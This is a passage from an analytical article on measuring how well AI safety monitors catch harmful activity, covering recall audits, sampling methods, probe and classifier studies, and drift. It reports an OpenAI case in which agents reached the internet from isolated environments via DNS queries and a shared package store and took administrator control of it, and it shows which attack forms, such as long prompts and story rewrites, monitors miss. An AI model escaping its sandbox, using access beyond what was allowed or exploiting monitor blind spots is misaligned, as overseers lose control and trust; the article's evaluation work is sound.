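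Buehler and colleagues recommend a stronger test for outbreak detection, in which evaluators add simulated outbreaks to real historical data and run many scenarios. For an AI company, this would mean freezing the monitor, letting outsiders choose incidents that its developers haven't seen, and placing them at unknown points in a few weeks of ordinary agent traffic. The test would then measure delays and false alarms at the same thresholds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which reported the replay, also covers simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, so parts of such a test may already exist.

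The September case is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors were running live and nobody knew in advance what would happen. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning and, according to The Tribune, resumed training on 1 October after 11 days.

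Those times cover the flag and the start of review, but not how long the model kept its access afterward. That matters because 18 minutes is long enough to send out a lot of data. OpenAI also chose to publish this case, and it comes from frontier training, the only workload with round-the-clock paging, so the three-minute response doesn't predict the response time for a flag on other traffic at the weekend.

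### The signals of May and June

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was 46 days before Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data.

The next alert came on 27 June, when an automated security tool detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By then other agents had taken administrator control of the store, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had put it out of service. They took the store offline that day and blocked the flaws they had found. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July,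 and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

Axios describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The June alert came two weeks before the breach, a far better margin than the 30 hours in the replay, but it did not lead to containment, so it provided no lead time if the measure is when the threat was contained. A faster monitor would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders already had a correct alert and a largely correct explanation of it.

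OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If the teams it pages can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are supposed to pause the activity. That rule would presumably have stopped the June run. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that pauses the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Evaluators can test both the rule and the safeguard with unannounced drills that insert a realistic alert and measure how long it takes for the activity to be paused.

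Buehler and colleagues also ask health agencies to record how each known outbreak was discovered, and to count those that a system detected late or only in retrospect. If an AI company kept a similar record, its entry for July would show that Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to the attack until 20 July.

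## Estimating what a live monitor misses

Many of the cases a monitor misses have no victim like Hugging Face to disclose them, so to find them, an operator has to search the traffic the monitor let through.

### Verification bias

Reviewers normally read only what the monitor flags. If they read 2,000 flags and confirm 900 of them, precision is 45%. To calculate recall, the operator would also need the number of true cases among the unflagged items, which nobody has read. The monitor flagged every case on record, so recall appears to be 100%. If complaints later reveal ten missed cases, recall still appears to be 900/910, or 99%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because patients who test negative seldom get the more thorough test that could verify the result.

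Reading more of the items a monitor flags doesn't show how many it misses. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study filters that select items for people to review, such as documents in a lawsuit. They prove that labels on the selected items alone can't put an upper limit on the number of misses. The proof compares two collections in which the selected items have identical labels. None of the unselected items are true cases in the first collection, and all of them are in the second. An evaluator who labels only selected items sees the same data either way, so any limit that holds for both collections has to allow for every unselected item being a true case.

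### Checking unflagged items at random

The direct solution is to draw an audit sample from the unflagged items and have people label it. Suppose a service has 10 million unflagged items, and reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no case. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged items could still be cases, which is about 10,000 misses. If the monitor has 900 confirmed catches, then

lowest plausible recall = 900 / (900 + 10,000) = 8%.

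The audit rules out some gross failures. If 1% of the unflagged items were cases, the 3,000 audited items would have included about 30. But the result is compatible with any recall from 8% to 100%. Finding one case would hardly narrow this range. The best estimate would then be about 3,300 misses, with a 90% interval from roughly 170 to 15,800, so recall could be from 5% to 84%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out how many labels a useful audit needs. To show that there are fewer than *m* misses among *N* unflagged items, when the audit finds none, it needs about

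(*N*/*m*) × ln(1/*δ*)

labels, where *δ* is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. For *δ* = 5%, the logarithm is about 3. For the monitor with 900 catches and 10 million unflagged items, the requirements are:

| Recall to be shown | Misses allowed | Labels needed, if none is a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 33,000 |
| 80% | 225 | 132,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 292,000 |
| 95% | 47 | 605,000 |

No other procedure with the same guarantee can use far fewer labels. The paper proves that the number of labels must grow in proportion to *N*/*m*, even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier labels and also labels every flagged item. At *δ* = 5%, the plain random audit needs only about three times the theoretical minimum.

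The table is optimistic because it assumes that the audit finds no misses. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would have 100 misses, and a sample of 132,000 would include at least one of them about three times in four. The monitor would fail an audit designed to show 80% recall that often. Estimating the number of misses accurately takes even more labels. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating the rate of a one-in-100,000 event to within 10% takes about 10 million random samples.

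The number of catches is also uncertain if reviewers check only some of the flags. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, then label 300 of the others and find none. With 95% confidence, the filter caught at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so its recall is at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower that bound to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%. These 800 labels are enough because about one sentence in 20 is relevant, whereas harmful items are much rarer in most AI traffic.

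The monitor and its threshold have to stay fixed until the audit is over. If developers retrain the monitor on the missed cases, they can't use those labels to show that the new version works, and they need a fresh sample for the next estimate.

### The same audit for a rare harm

Suppose nine of the monitor's catches concern biological misuse. To show 80% recall on that harm type, an audit has to rule out three or more misses, since three misses would lower recall to 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. This would take 6.3 million labels, nearly two-thirds of the unflagged items. A reviewer who read 20 items an hour would need almost 160 years of full-time work.

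Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem. If the 10 million items are one day's traffic, a month would yield about 270 catches and allow 67 misses, but the unflagged pool would also grow to 300 million, so the audit would need about 13 million labels. For the rarest harm types, human review of random samples can't realistically show that recall is high.

### Looking where misses are likely

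The theoretical minimum applies to audits that must work no matter where the misses are. Evaluators can learn more from each label if they have some idea of where to look for them.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the unflagged items into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. For example, suppose the monitor scored 100,000 of the 10 million items just below its threshold. Reviewers label 2,000 of these and find 20 cases, or 1%. They also label 1,000 of the other 9.9 million items and find none. The first group then contains an estimated 1,000 misses, with an interval from about 650 to 1,540. Even the low end of that interval puts recall at 58% at most (900/1,550), which a plain random sample of 3,000 items would almost certainly not have shown. Concentrating labels near the threshold can therefore reveal that a monitor misses a lot, but it can't establish high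 recall, because the second group could still contain up to 30,000 misses.

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection, usually based on a score. The evaluator then weights each case found by the inverse of that chance:

estimated misses = 1/*π*₁ + 1/*π*₂ + … ,

with one term for each case, where *π* is the item's chance of selection. A case with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, because on average nine others like it weren't selected. A case with a 0.02% chance counts as 5,000. These inverse-probability weights keep the estimate right on average even if the score is a poor guide, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

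Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this method to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the daily procedure:

1. Give each item a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, with a typical value if the score is missing.
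2. Multiply the item's number of views by the score plus a small constant.
3. Draw items with chances proportional to the results.
4. Have a language model label the selected items under a written policy.
5. Divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection.

With the same number of labels, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0 to 11.4 times as high under guided sampling as under sampling by views alone. This result covers three policy areas and a year of daily use, although Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential. In a simulation, guided sampling raised the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow.

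Following the score too closely when sampling can undo the benefit. When the simulation used the fourth power of the score, 20% of the sampled items were positive, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. A few items with tiny chances of selection had such large weights that they dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend following the score only as closely as needed to find enough positives.

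In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. They divide the items into strata, allocate labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and use a score to choose items within each stratum. They compared the methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the classifier got wrong 1% of the time, the combined method with 100 labels had about one-ninth the error of random sampling.

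On breast-cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. But importance sampling alone did better than the combination on a second set of digits. The lowest error rate in any of the six datasets was 0.44%, so the experiments don't show how well these methods find one miss in 100,000 items.

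OpenAI has a related tool, LASER, for finding conversations to evaluate. OpenAI says it combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data". Evaluators can use such a tool to collect examples of misses, but they can estimate the total number of misses only if they know how likely each conversation was to be selected.

### When the guiding score has the same blind spots

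Guided sampling works best when the second score is high for cases that the monitor misses. If the monitor and the second score both depend on blunt wording, softly worded requests get low scores from both.

Suppose the 10 million unflagged items contain 1,120 cases. The second score is high for 10,000 items, which include 120 of the cases, and low for the rest, which include the other 1,000. Reviewers label 1,000 of the high-scoring items and find about 12 cases, which gives an estimate of 120 for that group. They also label 2,000 low-scoring items and have an 82% chance of finding no cases there. Most such audits would report about 120 misses in total, roughly a ninth of the true number. If the reviewers found one low-scoring case, the estimate would be about 5,100. The estimates would be correct on average over many audits, but an operator who runs only one will probably get an estimate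 that is far too low.

The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it reflects only the variation in the sample, which contains none of the low-scoring cases. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the low-scoring items separately. If they find no cases among 2,000 labeled items, the monitor could still have missed up to 15,000 cases.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a guiding score that had become less accurate. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe. This is reassuring about outdated scores, but the degraded score still tended to be higher for violating items. A score that is low for the cases the monitor misses would harm the estimates more.

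A random sample avoids this weakness because cases with low probe scores are as likely to be in it as any others. OpenAI's reviewer model reads a random 5% of the items that the activation probes didn't flag, so each case it finds represents 20. With 10 million unflagged items, it would read 500,000. If it recognised every case and found none, the probes could have missed at most about 60. With 900 confirmed catches, the probes' recall would then be at least 94%, but with only nine catches of a rare harm, it could be as low as 13%.

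The 5% sample measures only the probes' misses that the reviewer model recognises. To find any harmful cases that both miss, the operator still needs people to read some of the items that both passed.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can label far more items than people can, but its mistakes affect the estimate. The cases it misses are easier to correct for. If the judge recognises at least half of the true cases, the evaluator can double the upper limit on the monitor's misses. In the 5% sample example, the limit would rise from about 60 to 120, and the lowest plausible recall would fall from 94% to 88%. The judge must achieve this recall on the cases that the monitor missed, which may be harder to recognise than ordinary test cases.

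False alarms cause more trouble when the harm is rare. With *p* as the true prevalence, *r* as the judge's recall and *f* as its false-positive rate, the share of items that the judge labels harmful is

measured prevalence = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Dobi and colleagues consider a harm that occurs in 0.1% of items and a judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The judge would label 0.19% of items harmful, nearly twice the true share, and about half of those labels would be wrong. The correction recovers the true 0.1% if the estimates of the judge's error rates are exactly right.

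If the harm occurs in one of a million items, the same judge would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each true case. The correction then subtracts one number from another that is almost equal, so if the evaluator estimates the false-positive rate at 0.101% instead of the true 0.1%, the corrected prevalence is negative. Measuring that rate to within even 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 harmless items with reliable labels. That margin of error would still be 100 cases per million, which is 100 times the true number.

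For a rare harm, it is usually best to have people check every item the judge labels harmful. In a sample of 500,000 items, this judge would raise about 500 false alarms, which a small team could read in a few days. This would remove most of the false alarms and leave the judge's misses as the main source of error.

The judge's error rates also have to be measured on items representative of those it labels. It may make more mistakes on heavily viewed or high-risk content, which a convenient set of test examples won't reveal. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random subset of the items the judge labels, and they weight the results in the same way. They report the uncorrected prevalence by default and correct it for the judge's errors when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that prevalence.

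### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator that already knows its monitor's precision and recall can estimate prevalence without another audit. The share of all items that the monitor correctly flags equals both flag rate × precision and prevalence × recall, so

prevalence = flag rate × precision / recall.

If a monitor flags 2,000 of about 10 million items with 45% precision and 80% recall, prevalence is 0.02% × 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.011%. That means there are about 1,125 cases, and the monitor misses 225 of them.

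Wang and colleagues use this formula to estimate how often attackers succeed in jailbreaking a language model. They measure how often a guard model's internal activity resembles a typical jailbreak, then multiply that rate by precision divided by recall. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values had a margin of error of about 28%.

The formula requires precision and recall figures that apply to the traffic in question. Reviewers can measure precision from live flags, but recall often comes from a laboratory test. If recall on live traffic were 8% instead of 80%, the same 900 catches would imply 11,250 cases, and reviewers couldn't detect the difference from the flags. Wang and colleagues had labelled examples, which let them recalculate both figures when they moved to another kind of jailbreak.

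Calculating recall from a prevalence estimate that was itself based on an assumed recall would also be circular. But if a random audit provides an independent estimate of prevalence, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to find recall.

### Seeded test cases

An evaluator can estimate recall by inserting known harmful test cases into live traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its recall on these seeded cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 94%. This takes 100 test cases, compared with hundreds of thousands of labels for a random audit. It is also the only practical way to estimate recall for harms so rare that the operator has seen few or no real examples.

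Recall measured on seeded cases applies only to those cases, which may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant attacks and 30% of disguised ones. If 90% of the seeded attacks are blatant, measured recall is about 89%. If only 30% of real attacks are blatant, live recall is about 50%.

Evaluators can look for signs that the seeded cases are too easy by comparing the monitor's scores for them with its scores for real catches. If most seeded cases score near the maximum while most real catches score only just above the threshold, there are probably many real cases just below it. A close match is weaker evidence that the seeded cases are hard enough, because the comparison leaves out real cases that the monitor missed. Evaluators should also remove seeded cases from the operator's own counts, since 100 extra correct flags would noticeably inflate precision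 for a rare harm.

### Comparing the monitor with independent reports

User complaints and employee reports can reveal cases the monitor missed. An evaluator can estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between these reports and the cases the monitor caught, using a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

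Suppose the monitor finds 200 cases and users report 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the 50 reported cases, or 80%. If it also found 80% of the unreported cases, then

total cases = 200 × 50 / 40 = 250,

and recall is 200/250 = 80%. The two lists together contain 210 different cases, so about 40 cases are on neither. With only 50 reports, the interval for recall runs from 67% to 89%.

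The calculation assumes that a case's chance of being reported doesn't depend on whether the monitor flags it. But people mostly notice obvious cases, which are also easier for the monitor. The same counts could come from these cases:

| | True cases | Found by the monitor | Reported by users | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 200 | 160 | 50 | 40 |
| Subtle cases | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
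| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 40 |

The monitor caught 80% of the obvious cases and 5% of the subtle ones, so its overall recall is 20%. An evaluator who sees only the last three totals would estimate recall at 80%. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval around that estimate without bringing it closer to 20%.

GovAI's objection to OpenAI's comparison with employee reports rests on this weakness. The monitor had flagged every case the employees reported, so the capture–recapture formula would put its recall at 100%, even if both had missed many subtle cases. The estimate would also be imprecise if there were few reports. If employees had reported only ten cases, the monitor could still miss about a quarter of cases like those.

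Estimated recall can also be too low. If a flag blocks the harmful reply, users never see it and have nothing to report. Reports then come mostly from cases the monitor missed, and the small overlap between flags and reports lowers the estimate.

User reports are more useful for some harm types than others. A fraud victim has a reason to complain, but someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot doesn't. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of harmful content on Pinterest and the number of confirmed user reports, so a fall in reports doesn't show that a monitor is missing less.

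When a monitor covers several harm types, flags for one can reveal missed cases of another. OpenAI describes a conversation in which a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The model had earlier advised against asking for money but then wrote the message. The system flagged the conversation because the user seemed distressed, and OpenAI calls finding the possible scam "a fortunate catch". An evaluator could collect scams found this way and count how many the fraud detector had also flagged. That would estimate recall only for scams in which the user shows distress, which excludes those run by calm professional fraudsters.

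A random sample of all traffic, both flagged and unflagged, can replace the user reports as the second list. Whether a case enters the sample doesn't depend on how obvious it is or whether anyone reports it. If reviewers find 50 true cases in the sample and the monitor had flagged 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%. The reviewers still have to recognise the subtle cases, and if one item in 10,000 is a true case, they would have to label about 500,000 items to find 50.

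## Checking whether laboratory results hold on live traffic

Random audits seldom establish a monitor's recall on live traffic, especially for rare harms, so operators also rely on laboratory tests. A laboratory result predicts live performance only if the test items resemble the traffic. Statisticians call a difference between the test items and the traffic a distribution shift.

### What can change, and which measures it affects

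| What changes | Recall for one harm type | False-positive rate | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each harm occurs | Same | Same | Changes | Changes if the mix does |
| What the harmful items look like | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| What the harmless items look like | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Users adapt to the monitor | Falls | Usually the same | Falls | Falls |
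| The watched model or the written policy | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| A harm type appears that the test left out | Unknown for that type | Same | Depends on how reviewers count its flags | Falls if the monitor misses it |

Within a harm type, a change in prevalence alone alters precision but not recall or the false-positive rate. If a type of fraud went from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 2 in 1,000, the precision of a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would rise from 47% to 64%. In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. When fraud doubles, it is usually because a new group has arrived with new scripts, which the monitor may be worse at recognising.

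Inputs within a harm type can differ in length, language or form. A monitor tested on short English requests may later have to process a 300-page document, a conversation in Tagalog or the log of an agent that has run for hours. User adaptation is harder to test for than these differences, because users keep changing their behaviour in response to what the monitor blocks.

A new policy can change the monitor's measured performance even if the monitor flags the same items. If the operator decides that romance scams now count as fraud, the scams that the monitor did not flag become misses, and the ones it flagged become correct detections instead of false alarms. Evaluators then have to relabel the old test set before reusing it.

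### Google DeepMind's cyber probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes under several of these shifts. They trained the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks. The test material included very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. They made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

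The harmless traffic also differed, with the training data coming from one Google product and the test data from another. The team set each threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts.

The table gives the share of attacks that each monitor missed. The last column gives the share of long, ordinary coding prompts that the monitor wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories | False alarms, long prompts |
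|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using only its highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
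| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe caught 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of long ones, so an evaluator who tested it only on short attacks would have missed this drop. Language models can have the same problem. Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

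The probe with the fewest misses raised many false alarms. It flagged 1.9% of short coding prompts but 44% of long ones, because a harmless prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce a high score. It also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rate on multi-turn attacks is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations.

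Two remedies worked for long prompts. One was to train on them, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The other was a better probe design, and the selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. After training only on short material, it missed only 3% of the long attacks.

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns, even though its training data had included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against people who adapt. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both kinds of attack, but running it costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe. The error bars are too wide to identify the best of the study's top probes.

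The study also combines all the error rates into a single weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The linear probe misses nearly every long attack, but its weighted error is only 6.2%. A version that uses a moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks but has a higher weighted error, 8.6%, mainly because it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts. The linear probe may be the right choice for a service with almost no long attacks, but the operator would need the separate error rates to see its weakness on them.

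### Anthropic's month of silent running

The Gemini study doesn't report how its monitors behaved after launch. Anthropic has published live-traffic results for a monitor that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The monitor ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Together, the two flagged 0.05% of all queries.

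Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The trial didn't measure recall. The evidence on recall comes from paid testers, who may differ greatly from the people who misuse the live service.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared several versions of the system, and three of them show how poorly a threshold can transfer. The team set the thresholds for these versions to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

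| Version | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 0.036% |

All three flagged less than expected, and two flagged little more than a third of the expected amount. In the last version, the small classifier can only reduce the number of flags, so part of that gap comes from the design. An operator with an alert budget of 0.1% could have lowered the thresholds and probably caught more attacks. On another service, monitors could flag more than expected. Monitors with the same threshold can also flag one group of users at different rates. The team found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a classifier that had the same flag rate on WildChat.

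The paper contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with an earlier system's 0.38%, which overstates the new design's advantage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% as an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same monitor would have a higher rate if measured by conversation. The older design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so most of the fall from 0.38% can't be due to the new architecture.

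Each study covers one narrow domain. Harmless security work resembles a cyber attack, and harmless chemistry resembles weapons work, but neither result can be used to predict how a self-harm detector will perform on a long novel or a nurse's questions. Evaluators of a multi-purpose monitor need a table like the Gemini one for every harm type. With 11 harm types, five kinds of input and 100 cases for each combination, they need 5,500 cases. It makes sense to start with the severe harms and the most common kinds of input.

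The low running cost may not hold on live traffic either. If a monitor had 11 separate probes that each passed 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and their errors were independent, the larger classifier would receive 46% of all traffic.

### Setting thresholds and running silently

The checks start before launch, when the evaluator sets the thresholds on a random sample of the operator's traffic. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the false-positive rate. If the evaluator picks the threshold that 10 of 10,000 harmless items reach, the apparent rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. On 10 million conversations a day, that range is about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of a million harmless items reach the threshold, the range narrows to between 0.094% and 0.106%.

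Live traffic also contains some true cases, which the evaluator has to remove before using it to measure false positives. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and the evaluator aims for a false-positive rate of 0.1% by setting the threshold just below the 1,000 highest-scoring items in a sample of a million. If 900 of those items are real cases, only 100 are false positives, and the actual rate is about 0.01%. People should therefore label the highest-scoring items before the evaluator sets the threshold. Chats, long documents and agent logs may each need their own threshold.

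Next, the operator runs the monitor silently, scoring live traffic but blocking nothing and alerting nobody outside the test team. A silent run shows how many flags reviewers will get for each harm type, how many of those are right and how late they arrive. It has to come before the monitor starts blocking, because people whose requests are refused rephrase them or leave. Similarly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that when safeguards block a model, the company can learn less about how it would act without them.

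Any existing monitor should stay on during the silent run, and someone has to respond if the new one flags a plan for suicide. A month that includes the Christmas holidays, as Anthropic's did, may have fewer requests from students and laboratories than a month in term time. A silent run also can't show how people will adapt to the new monitor, because they have nothing to adapt to yet.

The evaluator can then compare the scores from the silent run with those from the laboratory. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

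*D* = the largest value of |*F*(*s*) − *G*(*s*)|,

where *F*(*s*) is the share of laboratory items that score *s* or less and *G*(*s*) is the same share for live items. A *D* of 0 means that the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and a *D* of 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

This comparison can miss a rare harm. If a new kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic, it can change *D* by at most 0.001, even if every such request gets an extreme score. The evaluator therefore needs to compare scores separately for each harm type, and within each type separately for harmless items and confirmed cases, looking closely at scores near the threshold. The comparison for confirmed cases mostly covers scores above the threshold, because reviewers confirm few cases below it.

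### Has the monitor changed, or the traffic?

After launch, the operator should audit the monitor again whenever the watched model, the monitor or the policy changes. A probe reads the activations of one model, so a new model usually needs a new probe. A prompted reviewer can lose recall when the operator replaces the model behind it, especially if its instructions were tuned for the old model, as OpenAI's were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

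If recall falls between two audits, the monitor may have become worse or the cases harder. A fixed test set, which stays the same from one audit to the next, helps to distinguish the two. If recall drops on the fixed set, the monitor has changed. If recall holds there but drops on live cases, the traffic has. Evaluators can measure both effects by keeping old versions of the monitor and old samples of cases:

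| Recall | Cases from January | Cases from June |
|---|---|---|
| January's monitor | 80% | 68% |
| June's monitor | 84% | 72% |

Recall fell from 80% in January to 72% in June. The latest update raised it by 4 points, but the change in traffic lowered it by 12. An operator who compared only the two results might blame the update. With only 100 cases in each sample, neither effect would be certain.

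OpenAI similarly compares its models by having each one continue the same set of past conversations. It warns that it still has to check the results against live deployment, partly because newer models are better at noticing that a test environment is artificial. Recorded agent runs avoid that problem when the evaluator tests only the monitor, but they show how an older model behaved. A fixed set also loses its value if developers tune the monitor on it, so they shouldn't have access to it.

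### What small audits can repair

Full audits are expensive, so it would help if a few hundred labels were enough to keep a monitor up to date. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Regime-Conditional Verification* by adding a layer to an existing guard model. The layer has two small probes that read the guard's internal activity. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the operator's policy, and the other does the same for an "unsafe" verdict. If the estimated chance exceeds 50%, the layer reverses the verdict.

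The same estimates can reveal drift without any new labels. When probable errors stay above their normal level for long enough, the system raises an alarm, and the operator starts an audit:

1. People or a model judge label 300 recent items, and the operator retrains the probes on them.
2. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. If recall and the false-positive rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift, the operator accepts the repair.
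4. If not, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the operator retrains the guard model itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by mixing a new harm category into the traffic of Llama Guard 3. They used ten categories left out of the probes' training and ran each one ten times. The alarm went off in all 100 detection runs. In a separate 100 runs that included the repairs, 79 repairs succeeded within the label limit, 64 of them at the first attempt. With all the available data, up to 3,720 labels, 87 succeeded and the other 13 still failed.

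The alarm reacts only to large changes. The share of items from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%, and the median alarm came at 11.5%, after roughly 420 such items had arrived. A weapons request that occurs once in a million conversations would never set it off. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A simpler alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic also found all 100 campaigns. It went off a little later, at 13.4%, but had no false alarms in those 90 runs, so it may be the better choice for an operator with few reviewers.

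Repairs counted as successful also often brought little or no gain in recall. The new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points. In many runs, the audit mainly confirmed that performance was still acceptable. Even that result is uncertain, because each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the five-point tolerance.

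More labels don't help if the guard's internal activity lacks the information the probes need. In one run with disinformation, recall was no higher after 3,720 labels than at the start. Retraining the guard itself on 480 items raised its recall by 6.3 points, but in four of five attempts the retrained guard also blocked too many harmless items. After freshly trained probes were added, none of the five attempts had this problem.

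The most worrying failures occurred when one new harm followed another. After each repair, the system reset its baseline to the current mix of traffic. In two of five such sequences, the next harm, fraud in one and material harm in the other, raised no alarm. An audit happened only after an alarm, so nobody would have known whether the monitor was missing cases. An operator can avoid this by scheduling some audits in advance and by comparing traffic with the original baseline as well as the latest one.

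The test of the whole repair procedure used one guard model, short English exchanges and artificial drift. A language model supplied the labels, and its agreement with human labels on this dataset was good but imperfect (kappa of 0.77). Labeling live traffic would also take more work, because three hundred random items would contain almost no cases of a rare harm and the operator would first have to find some.

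### Leaving one harm type out

A test set can't contain a harm that nobody has thought of, but an evaluator can imitate the situation by hiding a known one:

1. Choose a harm type, such as fraud, and remove its cases from everything used to build the monitor. This includes the training data, the examples in its instructions and the data for setting thresholds.
2. Build the monitor from what is left.
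3. Measure its recall on the hidden type, at the threshold it would use in practice.
4. Put the type back, hide the next one and repeat.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of fraud when its training included fraud and 55% when it didn't. The 55% is the better guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar harm. The false-positive rate has to be the same in both tests, because otherwise the monitor trained without fraud may do well on fraud only by flagging more of everything.

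Overlapping categories can inflate the test score. If phishing emails remain in the training data under cyber offences, the monitor has already learned part of what fraud looks like. Harmless look-alikes in the training data can lower the score. A monitor trained on a bank's sample phishing emails, but on no real ones, may learn that all such emails are safe.

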